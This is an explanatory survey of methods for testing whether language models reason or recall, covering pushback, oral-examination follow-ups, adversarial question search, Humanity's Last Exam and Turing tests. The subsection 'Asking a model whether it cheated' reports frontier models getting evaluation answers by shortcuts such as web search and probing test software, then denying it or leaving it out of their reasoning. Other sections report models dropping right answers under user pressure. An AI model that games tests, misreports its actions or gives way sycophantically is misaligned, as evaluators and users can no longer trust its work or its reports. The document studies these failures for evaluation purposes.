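A model's reply to a challenge can show whether it reconsidered the problem. Huang and Zhang tested this with questions about whether one of two counters ends above a threshold after both are updated over many rounds. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its second replies. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84.6% of the replies with working reached the right answer. The model gave up its wrong answers far more often than its right ones.

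Claude Haiku 4.5 responded very differently to a user who stated the opposite answer. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and overall it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one case it wrote that it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. Both models ran with reasoning mode off, so Haiku had no hidden working where it could have checked the result. With reasoning mode on, an evaluator who sees only the final reply couldn't rule out a hidden check.

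A single sycophancy score also doesn't show how a model responds to different kinds of pressure. On the moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its judgement 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dispute had the larger effect, 21.7 points against 13.1. Across ten models, nine of them with reasoning off, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

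Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason are less likely to give way when challenged. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that they reduced sycophancy by up to 21.6% compared with other models in the same family, while larger models reduced it by up to 81.4%. Typical reductions were smaller.

Written working can also make a model less likely to abandon an answer when challenged, whether or not the answer is right. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers with prepared texts. When the text contained a full, correct derivation, the model abandoned the answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often with pushback than without it. When the text contained only the correct value and conclusion, the increase was 17 to 32 points. The model was also less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the text included the derivation that led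 to it, with an error in one round, though it still corrected that answer in 57% of replies under one form of dispute and 38% under another. The effect was uncertain when the researchers tried new problems. If it holds up, a model that recites a published solution in full may defend its answer better than one that worked out the answer but wrote down only the result.

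## Asking follow-up questions about how and why

To answer a follow-up question, a model has to give something its first answer didn't contain, such as a reason, another case or a consequence, whereas a challenge only requires it to keep its answer or give it up. Oral examiners ask people follow-up questions, and the viva that Turing imagined for his poet is a series of them.

### Running an oral examination

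After the model answers a question, the examiner asks five more in the same conversation. The examiner asks the model to give the reason for its answer, apply it to a new case, give a counterexample, describe the effect of changing one condition, and check something it said earlier. The examiner should write the marking rules before the test and repeat the whole conversation several times, because replies vary from run to run.

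In the invented exchange below, the model has just correctly answered "12 minutes" to the tank problem (60 litres at 5 litres a minute).

| Follow-up | Examiner's question | Model's reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why do you divide 60 by 5? | Time is volume divided by flow. | 1 |
| New application | A printer produces 8 pages a minute. How long do 120 pages take? | 15 minutes. | 2 |
| Counterexample | Describe a tank for which dividing capacity by flow gives the wrong filling time. | A 90-litre tank filled at 6 litres a minute. | 0 |
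| Changed condition | Suppose the 60-litre tank already holds 15 litres. How long does it take to fill? | 12 minutes. | 0 |
| Check | How much water is in that tank after 9 minutes, and does this fit your last answer? | 15 + 45 = 60 litres, so it is already full, and my last answer was wrong. | 2 |

The marks follow this rubric:

| Follow-up | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Explains that each minute adds 5 litres, and 12 fives make 60 | Quotes a formula without connecting it to the tank | Wrong or missing |
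| New application | Right answer | Right method with a slip in the arithmetic | Wrong method |
| Counterexample | A case that breaks the rule, with the reason | A case that breaks the rule, without the reason | A case in which the rule works |
| Changed condition | Right new answer | Says that the time gets shorter but gives the wrong figure | The old answer, or a change in the wrong direction |
| Check | Finds the conflict and corrects it | Finds the conflict but doesn't correct it | Misses or denies the conflict |

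The total is 5 out of 10, but the separate marks are more useful. This model applies its method to a printer, can't say where the method fails, and makes a remembered-answer error when the tank starts partly full, which suggests that it recalled the method. The last question mentions 9 minutes, the right answer to the previous question, so the examiner shouldn't raise the previous question's mark afterward.

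A model can also recall answers to follow-up questions. For example, textbooks explain why people divide volume by flow, and a leak is the standard exception. Questions about new cases are therefore better evidence of whether a model worked out its answer than requests for a reason.

### Fixed scripts and questions that depend on the last answer

A fixed script gives every model the same questions in the same words, so the evaluator can compare their scores. But a scripted follow-up can stop making sense if the first answer goes wrong. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MT-Bench, a test with two fixed messages per task. The first message asked a DeepSeek model for four headlines, and the model replied with a program that solves an equation. The second message still asked it to make the second headline more casual.

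An interviewer who reads each answer before choosing the next question avoids this problem and can pursue a weak point, but different models then get different questions. Kim and colleagues counted how many second questions depended on the first reply across MT-Bench's 80 tasks. In the fixed script, 27 did. When GPT-4o was the interviewer, it asked 54 such questions of another copy of GPT-4o but only 44 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the weakest model on the first question. It changed the topic more often with Qwen, so Qwen's score partly reflects easier or harder questions that GPT-4o was never asked.

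An evaluator can ask both tailored and fixed follow-up questions and report the results separately. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, a 2026 study of interviews with people, a language model asked each participant three to five follow-ups based on their answers, and one group also answered four follow-ups that were the same for everyone. Without the fixed questions, the researchers couldn't have separated the benefit of well-chosen questions from the benefit of asking more questions. The control wasn't perfectly matched, because the fixed questions and answers were shorter, with a median of 368 tokens against 532.

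### Automated interviewers

Human examiners are slow and expensive, so researchers have given the job to language models. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, split it between two roles. An "interactor" starts from a benchmark question and the model's answer, then asks up to five rounds of follow-ups about the knowledge involved. A separate "evaluator" marks each reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end the conversation early if a reply is hopeless. The final score is a weighted average over the *n* rounds:

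interview score = Σ *sᵢwᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = e^(−*i*/*n*)

Here *sᵢ* is the mark for round *i*. In a five-round conversation, the first round counts about 2.2 times as much as the last.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the interview exposes recall by training versions of Llama 2 7B on the test questions and answers from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The table also includes Meta's chat version of the model.

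| Version of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Interview score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat training | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Test set added to the chat training | 69.8 | 56.1 |
| Test set added to the earlier training | 76.8 | 51.2 |
| Meta's chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 |

The models that had seen the test gained up to 24 points in accuracy but lost up to 15 in the interview. Yu and colleagues conclude that models trained on a test set memorise it without gaining knowledge they can use elsewhere. The interview also flagged a case that a membership test missed, in which the test set was part of the chat training and the membership test barely distinguished questions the model had seen from those it hadn't.

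But the interview score depends heavily on how well a model converses. Meta's version was only 5 points more accurate than the first model but scored 11.6 points higher in the interview. The two contaminated models also lost marks for relevance and conciseness and tended to wander off topic, so the extra training may have made them worse at conversation as well as failing to add knowledge. The same doubt applies to Yi-6B, which beat GPT-3.5 in average accuracy, 75.4% to 72.1%, but scored 74.3 to GPT-3.5's 92.1 in the interviews. Yu and colleagues suspected contamination, and Yi-6B-Chat later showed the largest gap on GSM1k. But it also had the lowest MT-Bench score of the seven models, which suggests it was weak at conversation.

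Kim and colleagues' interviewer, GPT-4o, first alters the benchmark question, for instance by replacing a number with *x*. If the model gets the altered question wrong, the interviewer gives a hint and lets it try again. It then asks a follow-up question, which in mathematics is usually about the reason for a step. Altering the question exposed recall more than the other stages did. A small open model trained on MATH's test questions scored 84% on the originals and 8% on the altered versions.

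The models differed much less when asked for reasons. After a correct solution, the six models gave acceptable reasons 82% to 99% of the time, although their accuracy on the problems ranged from 8% to 44%. After a wrong solution, GPT-4o's follow-up score was only 17%, but the interviewer had asked it to clarify its mistakes instead of giving reasons, so that score measures something different.

*JudgeAgent* (2025) first gives the model a batch of questions from a public benchmark, then uses its average score to decide whether the follow-ups are easy, medium or hard. This wastes fewer questions, but a model that has memorised the benchmark will get harder follow-ups than its ability warrants. Evaluators also can't compare raw follow-up scores between models, since a strong model may have answered only hard questions.

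### The interviewer's errors and hints

Kim and colleagues told their interviewer not to reveal the answer in its hints. The table shows how the hints changed accuracy on MATH, in percent.

| Model | Original question | Altered question | After one hint | After two hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.4 | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
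| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |

Hints changed how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-70B started behind Qwen2.5-Math and finished almost 7 points ahead, and GPT-3.5 overtook Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues interpret this as measuring how well a model uses feedback. It could also reflect how much of the answer the hints revealed, or how much a model gains from any second attempt. As with challenges, a neutral branch that only asks the model to try again would show how much the content of the hint contributed.

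The interviewer makes mistakes too. Kim and colleagues checked samples of GPT-4o's interviewing by hand and found it about 90% accurate. If its errors were independent, about 41% of interviews with five judgements would contain at least one error. An early error can also affect later answers, for example when the interviewer rejects a correct answer and the model then abandons it.

When the interviews were run five times, the standard deviation of the scores on a set of science questions fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percentage points by the fifth interaction. On MATH, it rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points, because the interviewer's feedback only sometimes helped the model solve a hard problem. A difference of a few points between two models in a single interview run is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

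Yu and colleagues fixed the random seeds and turned off random sampling so that the same interview could be repeated, and they used only questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly. Because the questioner and the marker are separate, different models can mark the same conversation. Three human experts also rated replies from 100 conversations, and the automated scores correlated with theirs at 0.81. Yu and colleagues assume that the examiner is more capable than the model it examines, which is a serious limitation for anyone testing the strongest current systems. None of the models in their study or in Kim and colleagues' study had a reasoning mode.

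A more recent design, described in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), keeps the answers from the interviewer. In these chat-based examinations for students at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a hidden evaluator holds the rubric and tells the interviewer only what to ask next, so the interviewer has little to leak. The developers first tried the system on language models playing students, some of which tried to extract the answers or bluff. They invented a subject for this trial so that a model playing an ignorant student couldn't draw on its training data. The transcripts showed that the marking needed to credit only ideas that came from the student, not the interviewer.

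Both precautions would suit examining language models. If the questions are about an invented subject, the model has no stored facts about it to recall. A marker can also highlight where each correct idea first appears in the transcript and give no credit for ideas the interviewer mentioned first.

### Potemkin understanding

Examiners often begin by asking for a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a good definition is much weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

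Their argument concerns what an examination can rule out. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions can expose it. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. More exactly, let *f* be an interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A minimal set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might hold,

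*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from the sham villages of Russian legend. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, passing an exam designed for people doesn't guarantee that a model has understood.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce examples that met set conditions, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers after a correct definition.

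| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The paper doubled the error rates for judging examples so that random guessing would score 1. Its figure of 0.55 across all models therefore means that about 27.5% of the judgments were wrong, not 55%. The table shows the error rates before doubling. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that always writes out its working, did no better overall than the others.

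These results show that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use. The further claim that no person would fail in these ways has less support. Students also recite definitions that they can't apply, which is one reason for holding oral examinations. In response, Mancoridis and colleagues point to mistakes that they believe no one who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how people who gave correct definitions did on the same tasks.

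They anticipated the objection that one correct definition is too little to show understanding. In a simulation, they also required a model to judge several examples correctly before testing it on ten more, and found only modest improvement. But ten is a demanding standard if the model has to get them all right, because a model that judges 90% of examples correctly will fail about two times in three.

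Some of the errors may also be mistakes in execution. A person can know what a sonnet is and still write a bad one, and GPT-4o did recognise that its word failed to rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues, however, see such contradictions as a sign of incoherent concepts. To measure them, they asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which one it was. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wasn't running as a reasoning model, scored 0.09, so reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences. The scores vary too widely to assume that current models share GPT-4o's weakness.

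However the dispute ends, examiners should give marks for applying concepts rather than defining them. Nearly every model defines common concepts correctly, so a definition question can't distinguish between models.

### Conditions that arrive over several turns

An oral examination also reveals information gradually, and this alone can lower a model's score. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) studies tasks that a simulated user reveals one piece at a time. Because a user who never gives more than one piece per message may seem unrealistic, the researchers ran a side experiment that split each of 31 tasks into anywhere from two to eight pieces. The two models tested became slightly less capable, and their results varied much more from one run to the next, even when a task came in only two pieces.

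This matters for the fourth question in the tank examination. If the model answers that the partly filled tank takes 12 minutes, it may have applied a recalled method, or it may have lost track of a condition added late in the conversation. The examiner can tell which by starting a new conversation and giving the whole problem at once: a 60-litre tank already contains 15 litres and fills at 5 litres a minute. If the model now answers 9 minutes, it can solve the problem, and its earlier mistake came from the conversation. Repeating this comparison for each new model is safer than assuming that a result from 2025 still holds.

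### Why a model's account of its own method is weak evidence

The most direct follow-up is to ask the model how it got its answer. The model generates its reply in the same way as any other text. If it recalled that the answer to the tank problem is 12, it could still write that it divided 60 by 5, because people explain such problems that way. It can reread any working in the conversation, but it has no transcript of the computation inside the network.

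Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be mathematically correct and still be unfaithful. The steps a model writes before its answer can also be unfaithful. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites studies in which correct final answers often followed seriously flawed steps, so those answers can't have depended entirely on the steps.

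Changing a model's written steps to see whether its answer changes is a better test than asking the model how it got the answer. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they cut a model's working short and found it could still solve some school problems.

#### Inserting errors into partial solutions

Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. The steps were correct in one version and contained a false calculation in another. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives away half of the total, which leaves him with 28. The altered solution contained the false calculation 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and answered 27.

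Other models corrected such errors. In a problem about money, Gemini 3 Flash identified "$89" as a typo for $33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes, then used the right figure without identifying the wrong one. The table shows percent accuracy on 100 problems.

| Model | Correct steps | Steps with a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
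| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |

Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret the results at the top of the table as error correction, and the replies they quote support this. But GSM8K is public, and a model that had memorized an answer could also give it despite a false step. An evaluator could rule this out by repeating the test with unpublished problems. The small models' errors are just as ambiguous, because the instruction to complete a given solution may have led them to trust it. Aravindan and Kejriwal don't report whether reasoning mode was on. They also tested only how models treat steps written by someone else, and models may treat their own steps differently.

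The other four changes lowered accuracy by much less on average:

- **Changed units** cost 8.6 points. Some of these "errors" were only right answers in seconds instead of minutes, and Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that the questions don't always specify a unit.
- **A false claim attributed to the problem's author** cost 2.8 points. In one case, the claim that 40 + 5 = 4 led Ministral 8B to reinterpret the whole problem, although it never used the false sum.
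- **Missing steps** cost 2.2 points.
- **Irrelevant extra steps** cost 0.4 points. This test may be too easy, because in the paper's main example the added text mentions that Rachel is 19, which is the answer.

#### Asking a model whether it cheated

Evaluators may also want to ask whether the model looked up its answer or broke the rules in some other way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in July 2026, using exercises in which a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software for the answer.

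A language model reviewed the records of each attempt and flagged cheating. It may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the counts as minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the cheating rates for 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

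Constantin also writes that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong". AISI distinguishes more carefully between reporting an action and condemning it. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some reported the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The rates above imply only about 37 to 67 flagged runs per model, so any figure for how often one model confessed is fairly uncertain.

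The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. It often didn't mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to reason in writing, rarely did so for the action in question. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

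An evaluator therefore still needs the log of what the model searched for and opened, even when the model denies cheating. An admission needs checking too, because a model that tends to agree with the user may confess to something it didn't do. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator can ask the same question after runs in which the log shows no cheating and count the false confessions.

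## Searching for questions that make the model fail

An oral examiner uses the model's answers to choose the next question. In an adversarial search, the questioner does this to make the model fail, changing the question until the model gets one wrong. This finds particular questions on which the model fails, even if they are rare. Unlike a fixed test, it doesn't estimate how often the model fails on that kind of question.

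Recall is harder to rely on when the questioner is free to choose the questions because, as Shieber argued, nobody can store answers to everything that might be asked.

### Running a search

1. Write down the subject and the rules for a valid question. The rules for fair variants apply here too.
2. Decide in advance how many attempts each questioner gets.
3. Record every attempt, including the questions that the model answered correctly.
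4. Give each apparent failure to people who haven't seen the intended answer, and discard it if they disagree.
5. Ask the remaining questions several more times, each time in a new conversation.
6. Put them to other models, including some that the questioner never used.
7. Write a few close relatives of each failure, to see whether it belongs to a pattern.

Without the second and third steps, nobody can tell whether a failure turned up because the model is weak or because the questioner made many attempts. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 independent attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 500. A screenshot of one absurd answer could therefore come from a very reliable model.

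Even a complete record doesn't give the model's ordinary failure rate, because the questioner looks for questions the model is likely to get wrong. An evaluator who wants that rate has to draw questions at random from the same subject.

### Failures that disappear on a second attempt

Suppose a questioner tries 1,000 variants of the tank problem. On 900 of them, the model knows what to do but slips 5% of the time. In the other 100, the crack is partway up the side of the tank, and the model gets these right only 10% of the time. The questioner keeps whatever the model gets wrong and asks it again. These are the numbers to expect:

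| | Ordinary variants | Crack partway up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tried | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on the first attempt | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| Wrong on the second as well | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Wrong on all three | 0 | 73 | 73 |

If the questioner published the 135 failures as a benchmark after one attempt, the model would score 0% on it. On the next attempt it would score 38%, and somemight credit the developer with an improvement even though the model hadn't changed. A third of the failures were slips. Two retests remove almost all of the slips and make the weakness with cracks clear.

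Retesting also removes 17 questions that the model usually gets wrong but happened to get right once. Reporting how often the model fails each question is better than dropping a question after one success.

### From quiz questions to Dynabench

Researchers began building test sets this way when language models were much weaker. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues had people write quiz questions while looking at a model's predictions. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) reports that the writers first tried to make a system based on a search engine fail, and that the researchers then tested two neural networks on those questions. In a second round, the writers also tried to make one of those networks fail. Researchers built a similar test set for reading comprehension in 2020.

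*Adversarial NLI* (2019) repeated the search over three rounds of increasing difficulty. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The tank was empty at noon" contradicts "The tank was half full at noon". People wrote statements they hoped the model would misjudge. If the model judged one correctly, the researchers put it in the training data. If the model was wrong and other people confirmed the writer's answer, the statement could go into the test set.

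*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website for running such rounds on many tasks, always against current models. A test whose questions keep changing is harder to memorise, but the questions can drift away from what people would normally ask. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adversarial sets may overemphasise rare events, and that writers may concentrate on a few quirks of the model they are testing. It also found that most Dynabench tasks reported no human score, which an evaluator needs to tell a model's weakness from a bad question. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that one team at Stanford tried to keep its questions natural by giving writers prompts to start from.

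How hard a set is also depends on which models its makers used. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a test that most models failed when it came out in 2018. Google's BERT appeared soon afterwards and largely solved it.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent set of this kind, used models only to filter questions. It contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ran the project with Scale AI and offered $500,000 in prizes.

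GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 first tried to answer each question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Human reviewers then chose among those.

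Scores at the launch in early 2025 were very low. All the models had to explain their answers, and those marked "yes" in the third column are reasoning models.

| Model | Used in the filter | Reasoning model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | Yes | 6.6% |
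| o1 | Yes | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | Yes | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | No | Yes | 13.4% |

The filter more or less guaranteed low scores for the four models used in it. Grok 2 wasn't one of them and did no better, so the questions weren't hard only for the models used to select them. But the filter makes some comparisons unfair. On the text-only questions, o3-mini, which wasn't used in the filter, scored 13.4%, and o1 scored 7.8%. o3-mini may well be the stronger model, but o1 was at a disadvantage because nearly every question was included only after o1 had failed it.

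o1 still got some questions right. Phan and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a model can fail a question once and then guess it. They deliberately left such questions in, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero mean little. Editing may also have contributed. According to the reviewer instructions, models often solve a question once somebody tidies up the mathematical notation. Reviewers could ask for that after a question had passed the filter.

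#### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong answers in the key. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 30 of them. If a model solves 90% of the other 970, the filter keeps the 97 it misses. It also keeps all 30 faulty questions, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 24%. With a model that solves 99% of the sound questions, it would be about three quarters, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

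Humanity's Last Exam was at risk of including wrong answers, because reviewers didn't have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later paid people to report errors and had experts audit samples of 200 questions. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The figure for that subset would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question.

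A disagreement doesn't always mean the answer key is wrong. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Still, a model that answered every question correctly might score well below 100%, and score differences between the top models could reflect which of them make the same mistakes as the answer key.

#### Confidence on filtered questions

Phan and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. They take the calibration errors, which measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy and ranged from 73% to 89%, as a sign of hallucination. Some of this error comes from the filter. A perfectly calibrated model that says it is 90% sure will be wrong one time in ten, and a filter that keeps only failures keeps that one case and discards the other nine. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used in the filter and had errors of 73% and 80%, so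 the models probably were overconfident, but questions selected this way can't show how overconfident they are on ordinary questions.

#### What a right answer means here

Some of the questions test knowledge that nobody could derive, such as how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another question can be worked out: it describes a random process on a graph and asks for which kinds of graph the process has a certain property. The exam therefore mixes recall questions like those in MMLU with reasoning questions like those in LogiQA, and the total score doesn't separate them.

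If a model could solve a question only with web search, the organisers had someone check by hand whether the answer was easy to find, and removed the question if it was. This protected the exam at first, but its 2,500 questions have been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on them.

Scores rose quickly. Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4% on the 2,158 text-only questions for Grok-4, a model from mid-2025. To find out how much of any later gain is recall, an evaluator would have to compare scores on the public questions with scores on those the organisers kept private.

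### The Turing test as live questioning

In a Turing test, a person searches for questions that make the system fail, reading each reply before deciding what to ask next. The philosophical debate about what passing would prove is older than the experiments on current systems. What those experiments show about the systems depends mostly on what the questioners looked for.

*Who are you?* (2026) describes an early trial in which over 1.5 million players chatted for only two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, and in 60% of games when that partner was a model.

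*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) uses a design closer to Turing's. The interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. A machine that interrogators can't tell from a person should win half the games. The 284 participants, 126 of them students, each played eight rounds.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when its instructions told it to play a young introvert who knew internet culture, according to La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana en una prueba clásica*, a newspaper report on the study. They chose Llama-3.1-405B in 56%, which is too close to half to tell from chance. Neither model has a reasoning mode. Interrogators recognised both more easily when the models had no character instructions. In a second version with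 15-minute conversations, interrogators still chose two models over the real person in more than half of games.

#### Which questions worked

La Nación reports that most interrogators paid more attention to tone, humour, slang and small mistakes than to logic or knowledge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses 557 pairs of these conversations to test AI judges, notes that interrogators' accuracy wasn't consistently related to how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots.

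Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, recorded judges' reasons for their decisions. They ran 36 games in Finnish in May 2026, of 30 to 100 minutes each, with GPT-5.2 as the machine. They don't report the model's reasoning-mode setting. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which respondent they thought was human, rated their confidence and wrote down a reason. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, because Finnish is scarcer in training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish.

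They measured success with an identification ratio:

ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judgement is right, 0 at chance and negative if judges are wrong more often than right. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, a ratio of 0.03. The ratios for the 178 judgements made before the final verdicts varied with what the judge relied on.

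| Basis of the judgement | Judgements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Known or supposed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Style, slang and grammar | 58 | −0.35 |

Judges who relied on style did worse than chance. In 23 judgements they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and only two of those were right. Probing the model's limits looks like the best approach, but the evidence comes from 24 judgements, and the difference from other approaches narrowly missed statistical significance. The two researchers also agreed only moderately when they first sorted the judgements into categories.

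Segersven and Henttonen count the result as a pass because the final ratio didn't differ significantly from zero. With only 36 games, that is an easy standard to meet. The spread of the results gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about two times in three. The model's instructions also told it how long the human's answer was, an advantage most test-takers lack.

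None of these studies used judges with special expertise in exposing language models. Segersven and Henttonen cite the closest example, an earlier test among rock climbers. The model in that test handled climbing slang and facts well, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

#### Why sounding human is a different result

A model can adapt its answers well and still fail a Turing test, or pass one without adapting at all. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play an introvert, its pass rate changed even though its reasoning ability stayed the same.

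In the Finnish instructions, which GPT-5.2 wrote for its own use, the aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful", and the model may forget details, answer evasively and change its position. An oral examiner would take marks off for all of these. If a judge asks about the leaking tank, an immediate and correct "20 minutes" might reveal that the judge is talking to a machine. "No idea, I was terrible at maths" is a good reply in a Turing test, but an evaluator would learn nothing from it about recall.

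An evaluator can keep the live format but change the task. The questioner knows that the partner is a model, tries to make it give a wrong answer, and follows the seven steps above. This produces a list of confirmed failures instead of a judgment about who seemed human.

### Automated search

A program can also do the questioning, by proposing a question, putting it to the model and marking the reply. If the answer is wrong, the program asks similar questions to find out how far the weakness extends. After several right answers in a row, it moves to a different area. Unlike the automated interviewers in the previous section, it keeps a record of the questions the model got wrong and returns to them.

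The weak point of this kind of search is marking the answers. For the tank problem, the program can calculate the right answer from the numbers it chose, so the answer key is reliable. If a language model writes both the question and the key, a wrong key makes a correct answer look like a failure. A search for failures will then keep returning to the kinds of question where its keys are least reliable, so people have to check what it finds.

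*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes a search that learns from attacks people had written against a model, including those from Adversarial NLI, and generates similar ones. The purpose was to train BERT-Large, a small model by today's standards, to withstand the attacks that people wrote in later rounds. Evaluators could use the same design to measure coverage by running the automated search on attacks from the first round only, then counting how many kinds of failure from the later rounds it had already found.

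Programs and people are likely to miss different things. A program can try every combination of tank size, flow and crack height overnight, but it makes only the kinds of change that its designers specified or its question-writing model generated. A person came up with the car wash question, which a program that altered arithmetic problems would never have produced. But people also fall into habits. Half of the Finnish judges, for example, began with style, the least reliable clue they had.

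If both kinds of search cover the same subject, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching a sample twice:

estimated kinds of failure = (found by program × found by people) / found by both

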